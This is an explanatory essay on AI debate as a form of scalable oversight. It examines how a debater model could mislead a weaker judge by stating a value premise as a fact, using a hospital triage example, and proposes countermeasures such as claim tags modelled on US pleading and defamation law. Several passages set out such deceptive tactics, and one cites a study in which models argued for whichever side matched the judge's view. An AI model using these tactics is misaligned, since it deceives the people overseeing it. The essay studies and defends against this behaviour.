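# Detecting value premises presented as facts in AI debate

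## AI debate and value premises stated as facts

In AI debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a human or a weaker model, picks the winner. Researchers study it as an approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check directly. Many questions that people would put to such systems are partly about values, such as whether a hospital should adopt a tool or whether a risk is acceptable. On those questions, a debater can win unfairly by presenting a value judgment as a finding, so that the judge believes the evidence has already settled it.

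### How the debate game works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method in which two agents see a question, each state an answer, and take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum (one agent's gain is the other's loss), so each agent maximizes its own chance of winning.

That reward does not directly depend on honesty. The case for debate rests on a further claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, a lying debater will usually lose to an opponent who points out the lie, and training should push both debaters toward the truth. Irving and colleagues called this an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

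In their vacation example, Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob leads until Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the one line of argument that two strong opponents chose to contest, not every consideration for and against each place.

In a mathematical version of debate, a fast algorithm replaces the human judge and returns "true" or "false" for any statement. If both sides play optimally, debate before this judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that the final statement has a correct verdict and that the judge can compute it.

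The first experiment used images of handwritten digits that the judge could not see. Two programs each claimed a digit and then took turns revealing true pixels. A judge shown six random pixels named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%. Later studies used debates in language. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on disputed factual claims about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy more than a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time, and people with mainstream prior beliefs improved most, by 15.2%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used ten scientific and technological discoveries. Human judges improved, while results for weaker AI judges ranged from significant gains to losses.

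All of these experiments used questions with known correct answers. Irving and colleagues themselves remarked that it is easy to doubt debate on complex moral questions while trusting it to tell a cat from a dog.

### Descriptive claims, normative claims and Hume's point

A descriptive claim is about how things are, were or will be. A normative claim, or value claim, is about what is good, bad or acceptable, or what someone ought to do. A textbook from Western Michigan University gives the speed of light and a highway's speed limit of 60 miles per hour as examples of descriptive claims. The speed limit is a human convention, but a person can report it without judging it. Saying that the limit ought to be lower is a normative claim.

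Moral vocabulary does not reliably distinguish value claims from factual ones. The University of Hong Kong's *Module* on values cites a survey which concluded that many young people in Hong Kong see nothing wrong with corruption. That conclusion is purely descriptive, because it reports a moral belief without endorsing or condemning it. Similarly, a poll of doctors could check the claim "most doctors find this error rate unacceptable", but it could not settle the claim "this error rate is unacceptable".

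David Hume complained in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality move from "is" statements to "ought" statements without explaining the step. On the dominant twentieth-century reading, Hume meant that no evaluative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* explains that some interpreters disagree. They think Hume was denying only that strict demonstration can reveal right and wrong, which would leave room for probable arguments from facts to moral conclusions.

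Whatever Hume intended, the logical point holds. Pigden writes in *Hume on Is and Ought* (2011) that in a valid argument you cannot get out what you have not put in, so logic alone cannot produce a conclusion containing "ought" from premises that don't contain it. The logician Arthur Prior found exceptions. From "tea-drinking is common in England" it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. But the inference would be just as valid with the opposite recommendation, that New Zealanders be pampered, as a 2025 review of Gillian Russell's *Barriers to Entailment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes. So nobody could use such a sentence to recommend a policy.

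Pigden also warns that the rule does not show that values are mere feeling or that moral claims cannot be true. It holds for the same reason that a conclusion about hedgehogs needs a premise about hedgehogs. A judge can therefore apply it without taking a side on what morality is.

A debater could still try to get from facts to a value conclusion by using a definition. "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" is not valid by logic alone, but it becomes valid once someone adds what "bachelor" means. A debater might likewise insist that the facts make a tool unsafe by definition. But words like "safe" both describe and evaluate, and the debater would then have to defend the definition as a premise.

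A policy argument that lists only facts is incomplete. It also needs a value premise, a normative claim without which the conclusion does not follow. Max Diamond illustrates this with government-provided healthcare in Arc Digital's *Questions of Value and Questions of Fact in Political Discourse*. A supporter may mean that people have a right to it, which is a moral claim, or that it is the best way to lengthen lives and widen access, which evidence can test. Even the second version assumes that longer lives and wider access are worth having. Almost everyone agrees with that, so leaving it out does little harm. The omission is more harmful when people would dispute the missing premise if they saw it.

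### The triage example

Suppose a hospital compares how well an AI tool and its nurses sort emergency patients. The trial covers 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 are urgent.

| | Urgent cases missed (of 1,000) | False alarms (among 9,000 others) |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 40 | 900 |
| Nurses | 60 | 300 |

Two models debate whether the hospital should adopt the tool. Debater A opposes adoption and labels the statement "the tool is not safe enough" a fact. Debater B supports adoption. Both accept every number in the table.

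Compared with the nurses, the tool misses 20 fewer urgent cases but raises 600 more false alarms. Let *m* be the harm of one missed urgent case and *f* the harm of one false alarm, and assume that harms add up. The tool's errors then do 40*m* + 900*f* of harm, and the nurses' errors do 60*m* + 300*f*. The tool does less harm if 20*m* is greater than 600*f*, which means that one missed case must be worse than 30 false alarms.

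The trial provides the 20 and the 600, but not how to weigh *m* against *f*. It would help if the hospital measured how long false alarms keep other patients waiting and what happens to the urgent patients who are missed. Someone would still have to decide how much waiting, spread over how many people, outweighs one patient's death or disability.

Debater A's argument has a second, unstated premise, that one missed case is no worse than 30 false alarms. The phrase "not safe enough" hides this premise. It sounds as if the tool failed a test, and a judge could easily miss that the tool overlooks fewer urgent patients than the nurses do. Debater B can make the same mistake. "The tool misses fewer urgent patients, so the hospital should adopt it" also offers only facts as support, but it needs the opposite premise, that a missed case is worse than 30 false alarms. In a fair debate, the two would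 argue about how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case.

### What relabeling gains

Relabeling means presenting a value premise as a descriptive claim so that the judge treats it as settled by evidence. It helps a debater, first, because debate exists for cases where the debaters know more than the judge, and a sensible judge defers to them on facts. A judge who takes a value premise for a fact will defer on that too, though knowing more about triage data gives nobody special authority over how to weigh missed cases against false alarms.

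A real case comes from the UK, where ministers repeatedly said during the pandemic that they were "following the science". In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* (2025), the chair, Baroness Hallett, concluded that the phrase gave the false impression that decisions rested solely on the advice of SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group. Some of the experts suffered abuse and threats as a result. The Institute for Government, a think tank, also criticized ministers for looking to scientists "to make judgements only politicians can make". The phrase could mislead without any false statistic. The episode is evidence that experts' authority on facts can be extended to value judgments, but neither source measures how many people the phrase misled, so it doesn't show how often a judge would be misled in the same way.

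In her own account of March 2020, by contrast, Hallett reports the forecast of deaths, calls a loss on that scale unacceptable, and states the value behind that judgment, a government's overarching duty to preserve life. Readers who would rank that duty differently against liberty or schooling can see which sentence they disagree with.

Debater B loses that opening when the value premise stays hidden. The natural reply to an alleged fact is another fact, so B recounts the missed cases, A recounts the false alarms, and neither discusses how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one missed case. Irving and colleagues describe an informal game in which two people argue over whether a concealed picture shows a cat or a dog. The honest player narrows the dispute to a single pixel and then reveals it, which exposes the lie. No single fact can settle the triage dispute this way. Every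 number in Debater A's case is true, so B cannot refute A by correcting one. B has to show the judge that a premise is missing, which is harder to do in a few short statements.

Vagueness also helps a debater who presents a value premise as a fact. In the digit experiment, the honest player won 88.9% of six-pixel games when the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. By analogy, a debater who never says what "safe enough" requires hasn't committed to a standard and can change it during the debate.

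Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. A judge who already dislikes false alarms will find "not safe enough" obviously true and will not notice the value premise. This would do no harm in the vacation debate, because Bali's warmth counts in its favor only because the traveler likes warmth, and the traveler is entitled to decide that. The bias matters more in the triage debate, because the judge is deciding for 10,000 patients.

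### Deliberate relabeling and honest confusion

A debater may leave out a value premise in good faith. In *The blurred line between facts and values*, the philosopher Fabienne Peter argues that value judgments are so embedded in ordinary and scientific statements that they often go unnoticed. Economists, for instance, build theories on assumptions about rational behavior, which include judgments about what counts as rational. Similarly, a debater may call the tool unsafe and sincerely think the data show it.

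Two sides do not always disagree because of a hidden value. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzed three debates about the risks of AI, mostly among experts and people close to the field, and found that differences over values were never the largest source of conflict. The speakers disagreed more often about what will happen and how the world works. According to the study, its method recovers implicit premises as well as stated ones, so it should also capture values that people leave unspoken. Three debates on one subject cannot show what is typical elsewhere, but they give a judge reason not to assume that every argument about policy conceals a value dispute.

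Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, point out that a debater who defends a wrong answer while believing it is not lying, and that earlier experiments ignored this. They measured belief before any debate began. Four language models answered 300 subjective questions, many of them moral dilemmas, five times each and again in reworded form. The researchers kept only the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. They then told each model about a judge whose described outlook clashed with the model's own view, and let the model choose a side. The models tended to choose the judge's side, so what a model argues in a debate is weak evidence of what it believes outside one.

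The same comparison could distinguish the two kinds of relabeling, although Carro and colleagues did not try it. A researcher would first ask a model, with nothing at stake, whether "the tool is not safe enough" is a fact or a value judgment, then check how the model labels the sentence when it is debating to win. A model that answers "value" in the first setting and "fact" in the second is relabeling deliberately.

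Whether the debater is honest or dishonest, the judge's first step is to expose the missing value premise. An honest debater who sees it can then state and defend it, while a dishonest one will look for a better way to hide it.

### Four standards for a countermeasure

Stopping debaters from relabeling value premises as facts requires changing the protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) defines a protocol as the rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments. A new protocol might, for example, require labels on claims or send value questions to a separate judge. Four measures show whether such a change is worth making.

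The first measure of a detection mechanism is the share of relabeled premises it catches, but this means little without the second, the rate at which it objects to honest claims. In a debate with 40 claims, two of them relabeled, a mechanism that catches both but also objects to one honest claim in ten will raise about four wrong objections alongside the two right ones. A dishonest debater can use the confusion to discredit an honest opponent. How many wrong objections to accept for each catch is itself a value question, like the one about triage.

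The third concern is the added time and length. Irving and colleagues argued that debate works only if the number of statements stays reasonably low and further argument no longer sways the judge by the end. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of roughly 200 words. Adding one round to separate facts from values would make such a debate a third longer.

The last measure is whether a rule still works once debaters adapt. Training rewards whatever wins, so a rule that catches current wording also encourages wording it misses. Honest debaters can also become weaker. Irving and colleagues described a possible cycle in which both agents learn honesty, forget how to point out lies because there are none to practice on, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again. Relabeling could return in the same way after a rule seemed to have eliminated it.

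No published experiment appears to have planted value premises in AI debates, labeled them as facts, and counted how many a judge or mechanism detected. Estimates for all four measures must come from other settings, such as courtrooms, science advice, argumentation software and AI experiments built for other purposes.

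## Claims that mix fact and value

To count how many relabeled premises a mechanism catches, someone must first decide which claims are factual and which are value claims. Some philosophers doubt that this is possible for the claims that matter most in policy. If they are right, either label will often be partly wrong, and a debater accused of relabeling can reply that the claim was partly factual. This problem would affect every mechanism that depends on sorting claims.

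A claim can mix fact and value through its wording, how much evidence someone requires before accepting it, or the choice of what to measure. The triage debate contains examples of each.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

A thick term both describes and evaluates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts "selfish" with the thin term "bad", which tells the listener almost nothing about what happened. A selfish act must involve people giving themselves a certain priority over others. "Safe" appears to be thick too. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on Phil-RISK, an EU-funded philosophy project, reports that risk and safety are thick concepts with an objective side, but that no purely descriptive analysis captures them.

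Putnam (2004) argues in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* that a thick term such as "cruel" cannot be split into a description and an attitude, because nobody can state the descriptive part without using "cruel" or a synonym. If "cruel" meant "causes deep suffering", plus disapproval, a judge could check the description and set the disapproval aside. But before anesthesia, surgeons caused great pain and were not normally cruel. Someone who corrupts a young person to stop them from fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain. To see what cruel acts have in common, a speaker has to understand, at least in imagination, why people condemn them.

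Similarly, "safe" is hard to split into a fact and a value judgment. Suppose Debater A defines a safe triage method as one that misses at most 50 of 1,000 urgent patients. The tool misses 40, so it meets the definition. But if all 40 were small children, many people would refuse to call it safe. Debater A could add a clause about children, but only after thinking about which harms matter most.

A technical definition doesn't remove the evaluation either. Dupré, in *Fact and Value*, imagines psychologists who define a violent child as one who commits more than five acts of aggression an hour. One of them tells a boy's parents that he is violent and insists that the remark is purely factual. The parents will still hear a criticism, and the definition is useful only because people want to know whether a child's behavior is bad.

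Most philosophers nevertheless think that the two parts of a thick term are separable in principle, according to *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive* (Willemsen and Reuter, 2021). Willemsen and Reuter tested how ordinary speakers understand twelve such terms. The 779 people in the analysis read sentences like "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy" and rated from 1 to 9 whether the speaker contradicted herself. For comparison, sentences that were contradictory in meaning, such as calling something a couch while declining to call it furniture, averaged 7.33. Saying that Zoe ate some of the cookies only suggests that she left a few, and denials of such suggestions averaged about 3.

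Negative thick terms scored about 7.2, almost as high as the contradictions in meaning, and positive ones scored about 6.1. When the terms described behavior, "cruel" had the highest average, 8.05, and "honest" the lowest, 5.12. People seem to hear the evaluation as close to part of the word's meaning, especially when it is negative. High scores don't settle the dispute between Putnam and his opponents, because they fit both the view that the evaluation is a separable part of the meaning and the view that it is inseparable. Willemsen and Reuter tested only ethical adjectives, and "safe" was not among them.

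Willemsen and Martens, in *Does Evaluative Language Provide Reasons to Act?*, studied whether evaluative words sway listeners for or against an option, as a debater would want them to. In one study, about 400 people read that Sally was weighing an option and that Amy described it to her in a word. They rated how Sally would take this, from −4 (strongly against the option) to 4 (strongly in favor). Negative thick terms such as "cruel" averaged −2.10, positive ones such as "generous" 2.39, and descriptive words such as "uncommon" 0.58. In another study, 601 people rated how contradictory it was for a speaker to use an evaluative word but deny that anyone should have acted differently. These denials scored 3.80 out of 9, compared with 8.01 for contradictions in meaning.

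A dishonest debater could exploit the difference between these results. "Not safe" will count against the tool as soon as the judge hears it. If Debater B objects that this is a value judgment, Debater A can answer that it only described the tool and recommended nothing. A judge who reacts as the participants did won't find that answer contradictory. Software might help flag such words. *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, by Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen, presents a method that uses collections of text to distinguish evaluative adjectives such as "courageous" and "awful" from descriptive ones such as "narrow". A flag on "safe" would warn the judge that the word is evaluative, but the judge would still have to find out what Debater A means by it.

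### How much evidence is enough

Even a claim without thick terms can depend on a value when someone decides whether to accept it. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953):

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
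4. How strong it must be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of doing science.

Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. People rightly demand more evidence for the first, because a mistake could kill someone. Philosophers now use the term "inductive risk" for the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

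Statisticians make the same kind of decision when they choose a significance level. At the 5% level, they accept a one-in-twenty chance of announcing a difference where none exists. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

In the triage trial, suppose that the tool's 40 missed patients and the nurses' 60 were all different people, which is the assumption least favorable to the tool. That gives 100 patients whom one side missed and the other caught. If the tool and the nurses were equally likely to make such a mistake, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would occur about 5.7% of the time. Debater A can therefore truthfully say, at the 5% significance level, that the tool does not miss significantly fewer urgent patients than the nurses, but the same claim would be false at the 10% level.

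Mazur, Marino and Becker, in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, warn about this use of "significant". They imagine a study of radiation and colon cancer whose result, at 6%, narrowly misses the 5% significance level. Technically, the hypothesis of no effect is not rejected, although the data clearly suggest that radiation caused cancers. The hospital's choice of level depends on which mistake is worse. If it wrongly credits the tool with an advantage, it accepts 600 more false alarms for no benefit, whereas if it wrongly dismisses a real advantage, it goes on missing about 20 more urgent patients in every 10,000.

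Many of Rudner's contemporaries replied that scientists could report only how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether to accept it. On this view, Debater A would report the 5.7% and leave out "significantly". Rudner answered that anyone who reports a probability has already accepted another hypothesis, that this probability is correct. Accepting that hypothesis also requires deciding how much evidence is enough.

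Douglas develops this answer in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. An estimate of uncertainty might itself be wrong, so someone must judge whether it is reliable enough to use. Reporting the estimate moves the value judgment into that decision, where people are less likely to notice and discuss it. Researchers also cannot report an uncertainty that nobody has measured. For example, those who study causes of death often rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows their error rates well.

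Rudner's answer is weaker as an objection to separating facts from values in a debate, because it shows that some judgment about sufficient evidence always remains, but not that this judgment is always important. When Debater A reports 5.7%, the judge must still trust that the hospital counted correctly and that the test was suitable. If both debaters accept this, and no plausible error in the count would change the decision, the remaining value judgment does no harm. Douglas accepts that values matter little where the uncertainty is tiny. Douglas also keeps Hume's rule that evidence and values are logically different, even when a value helped someone decide which description to use. Reporting the number is therefore better than reporting "significant", because it lets the judge choose the significance level.

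### What to measure

Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls an empirical claim "mixed" if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgment. An example is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Psychologists measure well-being as a balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, as satisfaction with life or as good functioning. Each choice implies a view about what makes a life go well and limits what a researcher can find. For example, a life-satisfaction questionnaire can never identify a constant complainer whose life is in fact going well.

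In the triage debate, "The nurses are more accurate than the tool" also sounds purely factual, and it is true. The nurses made 360 errors on 10,000 patients (96.4% correct), and the tool made 940 (90.6% correct). But this count treats one missed urgent patient as exactly as bad as one false alarm, so using the word "accurate" settles the dispute in Debater A's favor before anyone has discussed it. Debater B can do the same by reporting that the tool finds 96% of urgent patients and the nurses only 94%, a measure that gives false alarms no weight.

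Even the raw counts depend on earlier decisions. Douglas describes a 1978 study in which researchers fed rats dioxin, a toxic chemical, and examined slides of their livers for tumors. Over the next fourteen years, three groups reexamined the slides and reached different conclusions about the cancer rates. Undercounting tumors makes dioxin look safer than it is and encourages weak regulation, while overcounting them encourages needless regulation. The disagreement doesn't prove that values influenced the counts, since the slides may have been hard to read. But Douglas argues that anyone judging an ambiguous slide has to risk one error or the other, and that a responsible judge considers which would be worse.

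Someone likewise had to decide which 1,000 triage patients were urgent. Douglas notes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. If doctors had counted every doubtful chest pain as urgent, the totals for both the tool and the nurses would have been different.

Alexandrova identifies two dangers in mixed claims. Researchers may fail to notice the values in their measures, and they may impose values that the people they study have good reason to reject. As an example of the first danger, Alexandrova reports that a British Treasury economist told a civil servant that cost-benefit analysis is "what evaluation means". A debater could similarly fail to notice that "accurate" contains a judgment about harm.

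### Which values need separating

The distinction between facts and values is still useful. Putnam argues against a dichotomy, the idea that every meaningful judgment must be one or the other. Ordinary distinctions can help even though they don't always apply. We can tell that "the tool missed 40 urgent patients" is descriptive and "the hospital ought to buy the tool" is not, without having to classify "safe".

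In reply to the objection that facts and values are inseparable, Mazur, Marino and Becker argue that in practice only blatant value statements need separating from factual ones. Values that all the contending groups share, or that are too subtle to affect the decision, can stay mixed with the facts. For example, people deciding about a nuclear plant can ask how many cancers a year it will cause and, separately, how many they should accept in exchange for its electricity. Mazur, who had tried to referee a dispute between experts on power lines, thought that wording that made claims hard to test was a bigger obstacle than any deep entanglement of fact and value.

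This reply greatly reduces the work. Both triage debaters assume that missing an urgent patient is bad, and a judge gains nothing by making them defend it. But the reply doesn't settle who decides which values are shared, and a dishonest debater will want to influence that decision. Debater A might say, "Everyone agrees that patient safety comes first." Debater B can hardly deny this, and A then concludes that the hospital should reject a tool that makes more errors. Both debaters do value patient safety, but that doesn't determine how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case, which is what they disagree about.

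An opponent's silence isn't good evidence of agreement either. Mazur, Marino and Becker were thinking of real interest groups, whose members would complain if someone misdescribed their values. The two models in an AI debate represent only themselves. Debater B may leave a contested value unchallenged because another argument looks more likely to win. The patients who would wait longer because of false alarms have no chance to object.

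A dishonest debater can also do the opposite and treat harmless values as contested. Debater B could demand a defense of "urgent", then of "missed", then of "harm". As Rudner argued, accepting any claim involves a value judgment about whether the evidence is sufficient, so B would never run out of challenges, and an honest opponent would use up its turns answering them.

The judge can limit both tactics by asking whether the verdict would change if a value were replaced with another that affected people hold. In the triage debate, the verdict changes if a missed case counts as worse than 30 false alarms, so the debaters must state the weight they give a missed case. No comparable group thinks that missing urgent patients is good, so the debaters don't need to state that it is bad. Alexandrova recommends a similar approach for research, which involves making the values in a measure explicit,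 checking whether they survive disagreement, and consulting the people concerned. Consultation matters because the judge needs evidence independent of the debaters, such as a survey, about what patients and staff value.

### Measurement, standard and verdict

Debaters can apply this check by rewriting a mixed claim in three parts. The measurement is what someone observed. The standard is what result would be good enough, including how much each kind of error matters. The verdict is whether the measurement meets the standard. In the triage debate, the two sides might write the following.

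| | Debater A | Debater B |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Tool: 40 missed, 900 false alarms. Nurses: 60 missed, 300 false alarms. | The same |
| Standard | Prefer the method that does less harm, counting a missed case as 20 false alarms. | The same rule, counting a missed case as 50 false alarms |
| Harm, in false alarms | Tool 1,700; nurses 1,500 | Tool 2,900; nurses 3,300 |
| Verdict | Not safe enough to replace the nurses | Safe enough to replace them |

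The debaters agree on the measurement, and each verdict follows by arithmetic. The judge can see that they disagree only about how much weight to give a missed case. The same rewriting works for "significantly", where the standard is the chosen significance level, and for "more accurate", where the standard is that all errors count equally.

Alexandrova considers a similar method, based on the philosopher Ernest Nagel's work, that turns mixed claims into conditional ones. "Happiness can impede well-being" becomes "if well-being means functioning well over a lifetime, happiness can impede it". She objects that someone must still choose the definition, and that such choices recur throughout a study. Leaving them all to philosophers or voters would also waste what scientists have learned about values from facts. For instance, psychologists consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being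 because they know how institutions harm orphans.

Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, replies that whoever chooses the standard can listen to the scientists, and would do the job badly if they didn't. Peters adds that stating a definition in the claim helps keep people from overlooking or imposing a value. In a debate, Peters has the stronger case, because rewriting only needs to show the judge the value, not remove it. Alexandrova's point about recurring choices still applies to the measurement, which contains the word "urgent". If Debater B can show that another reasonable definition of "urgent" would change the verdict, the debaters should rewrite that word too.

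Putnam's objection is also much weaker here, because the three parts only have to state what Debater A is relying on in this decision, not everything that "safe" means. If A also cares about which patients the tool misses, A can add that to the standard, where Debater B can challenge it.

A dishonest debater can still hide a value judgment in the standard. "The accepted figure is 20 false alarms per missed case" sounds like another measurement. A judge can check whether a regulator uses that figure, but whether this hospital should follow the regulator is a value question. A debater could also choose a standard to fit the data. If A says a safe method misses at most 35 urgent patients in 1,000, the tool fails because it missed 40. The judge should then apply the same limit to the nurses, who missed 60.

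## Claim tags and how courts treat such labels

Splitting "the tool is not safe enough" into a measurement, a standard and a verdict exposes the value in it, but a dishonest debater has no reason to split it. Claim tags would require debaters to disclose such values by labeling every claim "fact" or "value", at the risk of a penalty for a false label. US courts have long experience with similar labels, because people in lawsuits often gain by calling a conclusion a fact, or a fact an opinion.

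### A tagging rule

The rule could work as follows.

1. Every claim carries one tag. "Fact" means that evidence could settle the claim without anyone deciding what is good, bad or acceptable. "Value" means that someone would have to decide that too.
2. The opponent may challenge a tag and give a reason.
3. The judge rules on the tag alone and leaves the truth of the claim for later.
4. A debater who loses the ruling must rewrite or retag the claim and takes a penalty. A challenger who loses takes a smaller one.

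In the triage debate, Debater A tags "the tool is not safe enough" as fact. Debater B challenges the tag because the trial results cannot establish how many false alarms are acceptable. The judge agrees and penalizes A. A might then replace the sentence with one claim tagged as fact, "the tool misses 20 fewer urgent patients and raises 600 more false alarms", and one tagged as value, "one missed patient is no worse than 30 false alarms". The debaters can then argue about the second claim.

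Some claims that mention a standard should still be tagged "fact". For example, "The tool fails the hospital's written limit" is a factual claim because anyone can check it, but "The hospital should keep that limit" needs a separate "value" tag.

### Conclusions that plaintiffs plead as facts

Early in a federal lawsuit, the defendant can ask the judge to dismiss it. The judge has seen no evidence and must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. A plaintiff therefore gains by writing a conclusion as if it were a factual allegation, much as a debater gains when a debate judge mistakes a value premise for a factual finding.

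In *Papasan v. Allain* (1986), the plaintiffs objected to how Mississippi divided the income from public land held for its schools. They argued that schools in the Chickasaw counties received less than others, which deprived children there of a "minimally adequate education". The U.S. Supreme Court replied that it did not have to accept "a legal conclusion couched as a factual allegation". The plaintiffs had not alleged that the schools failed to teach children to read or write, or that they left out the basics.

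Much like "safe enough", "minimally adequate" is used to claim that something falls short without stating by how much or by what standard. The Court disregarded the phrase but did not throw out the whole case. It considered the unequal funding, which the plaintiffs had alleged in detail and public records confirmed, and sent the case back to the lower courts to decide whether the Constitution allowed that inequality.

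The U.S. Supreme Court later made this into a general method. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the plaintiffs accused telephone companies of agreeing not to compete. The Court set aside the bare assertion of an agreement and considered the remaining allegation, that the companies had behaved alike. It found this insufficient because companies acting independently might well do the same.

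Two years later came *Ashcroft v. Iqbal*, which Justia's *McFadyen et al v. Duke University et al* reproduces as an exhibit. Federal agents had arrested Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani Muslim, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and held him under harsh conditions. He alleged that the attorney general and the director of the FBI had agreed to this solely because of his religion, race or national origin. By five votes to four, the justices ruled against him in two steps:

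- They identified the allegations that were mere conclusions, including the one about the officials' motive, and refused to assume that these were true. They stressed that they did so because the allegations were conclusory and not because they were far-fetched.
- They assumed that the remaining allegations were true and asked whether these made the claim plausible. Iqbal had alleged that the FBI detained thousands of Arab Muslim men and that the two officials approved restrictive conditions until the FBI cleared them. The justices thought a lawful search for people connected to the attackers was a likelier explanation than discrimination.

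A debate judge could copy both steps, first setting aside "not safe enough" and then asking whether the trial's numbers, taken as true, support rejecting the tool. They do so only with a premise about how bad a missed patient is compared with a false alarm, and the judge would see that A's argument lacks this premise. A judge who corrected the tag but skipped the second step might still feel that the 900 false alarms were enough reason to reject the tool.

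### Facts that writers present as opinions

People sued for defamation have the opposite incentive. For years many American courts held that the Constitution fully protected opinions but not false statements of fact, so a writer gained by calling an accusation an opinion.

The leading test comes from the D.C. Circuit's *Ollman v. Evans* (1984). Two newspaper columnists had written about Bertell Ollman, a Marxist professor whom a search committee had nominated to head a department at the University of Maryland. They quoted an anonymous political scientist who said that Ollman had "no status within the profession". The court considered four factors:

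- whether the words have a precise meaning that people share
- whether anyone could prove the statement true or false
- what the rest of the article signals to a reader
- what readers expect from that kind of writing.

The court concluded that the remark was opinion because readers would take "no status" as exaggeration. It appeared on a commentary page, in a column that also reported Ollman's post at a respected university and his nomination. Five of the eleven judges dissented in part. Judge Robert Bork, who voted with the majority, wrote that he would have joined the dissenters if he had been forced to classify the remark as either "opinion" or "fact". A statement about what a profession thinks of someone is a factual claim about other people's opinions.

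The first two factors would help a judge rule on tags. The D.C. Circuit noted that an accusation of crime depends on social norms but still counts as factual, because people understand those norms the same way. It also described a court that treated calling a judge "corrupt" as a factual charge but found "incompetent" too vague. By the same reasoning, "unsafe" could be a factual claim in a hospital that had defined the word precisely, but not in the triage debate, where the two sides apply different standards.

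The other two factors would do harm because they concern how a reader will take the statement. That is the right question when a court wants to know whether someone's reputation suffered. But in a debate full of trial data, "not safe enough" sounds like one more result, so the more convincingly a debater presented this value judgment as a fact, the more likely a judge who relied on context would be to approve the tag.

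In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a sports columnist's claim that a high school wrestling coach had lied under oath about a brawl at a match. The newspaper argued that this was opinion, but the Court refused to create a separate protection for whatever a writer calls opinion. It reasoned that someone who says "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies knowledge of facts showing that Jones lied, and can do as much damage as someone who simply calls him a liar. The Court asked whether a reasonable reader could find a provably false assertion in the column. Here, anyone could check the accusation by comparing the coach's testimony at two hearings. By contrast, the Court said that a writer could safely accuse a mayor of "abysmal ignorance" for accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin, since nobody can prove that judgment false.

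A tagging judge needs the same test for claims tagged as value. If Debater B says "in my judgment, staff will soon learn to handle the extra false alarms" and tags it as value, the judge should reject the tag because the sentence is a prediction that the hospital could test.

### Where the legal comparison breaks down

The line between law and fact differs from the line between value and fact. The claim in *Twombly* that the companies had agreed not to compete and the claim in *Iqbal* about the officials' motive were both descriptive claims rather than value judgments, but the Court set them aside because they lacked supporting detail. A debate judge who followed these cases closely would reject the "fact" tag on unsupported descriptive claims, even though the tag is correct and the claims lack only evidence.

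After a court sets a conclusion aside, it can also consult statutes and earlier decisions to determine what counts as an unlawful agreement. The triage judge has no comparable source for how many false alarms are as bad as a missed patient, so the debaters still have to argue about values after a correct ruling on the tag.

Even the line between law and fact is partly a matter of choice. Thornburg's *Law, Facts, and Power* quotes the legal scholar Walter Wheeler Cook, who wrote in 1921 that there is no logical distinction between the statements courts call facts and those they call conclusions of law. Thornburg explains that "speeding", "careless" and "negligent" are all conclusions, and so is "car". On a scale from specific to general, courts call the specific end fact, the general end a conclusion, and something in between a "mixed question" of law and fact. Commentators largely agree that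 policy, more than logic, determines where courts draw these lines.

Triage claims lie on a similar scale. "The tool missed 40 urgent patients" is near the specific end, "the tool is less accurate than the nurses" is in the middle, and "the tool is not safe enough" is near the general end. A third tag, "mixed", would describe the middle better, but debaters could then put it on every claim and disclose nothing. The rule works better if debaters have to split each mixed claim into claims that each take one tag.

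### How much the judge's discretion matters

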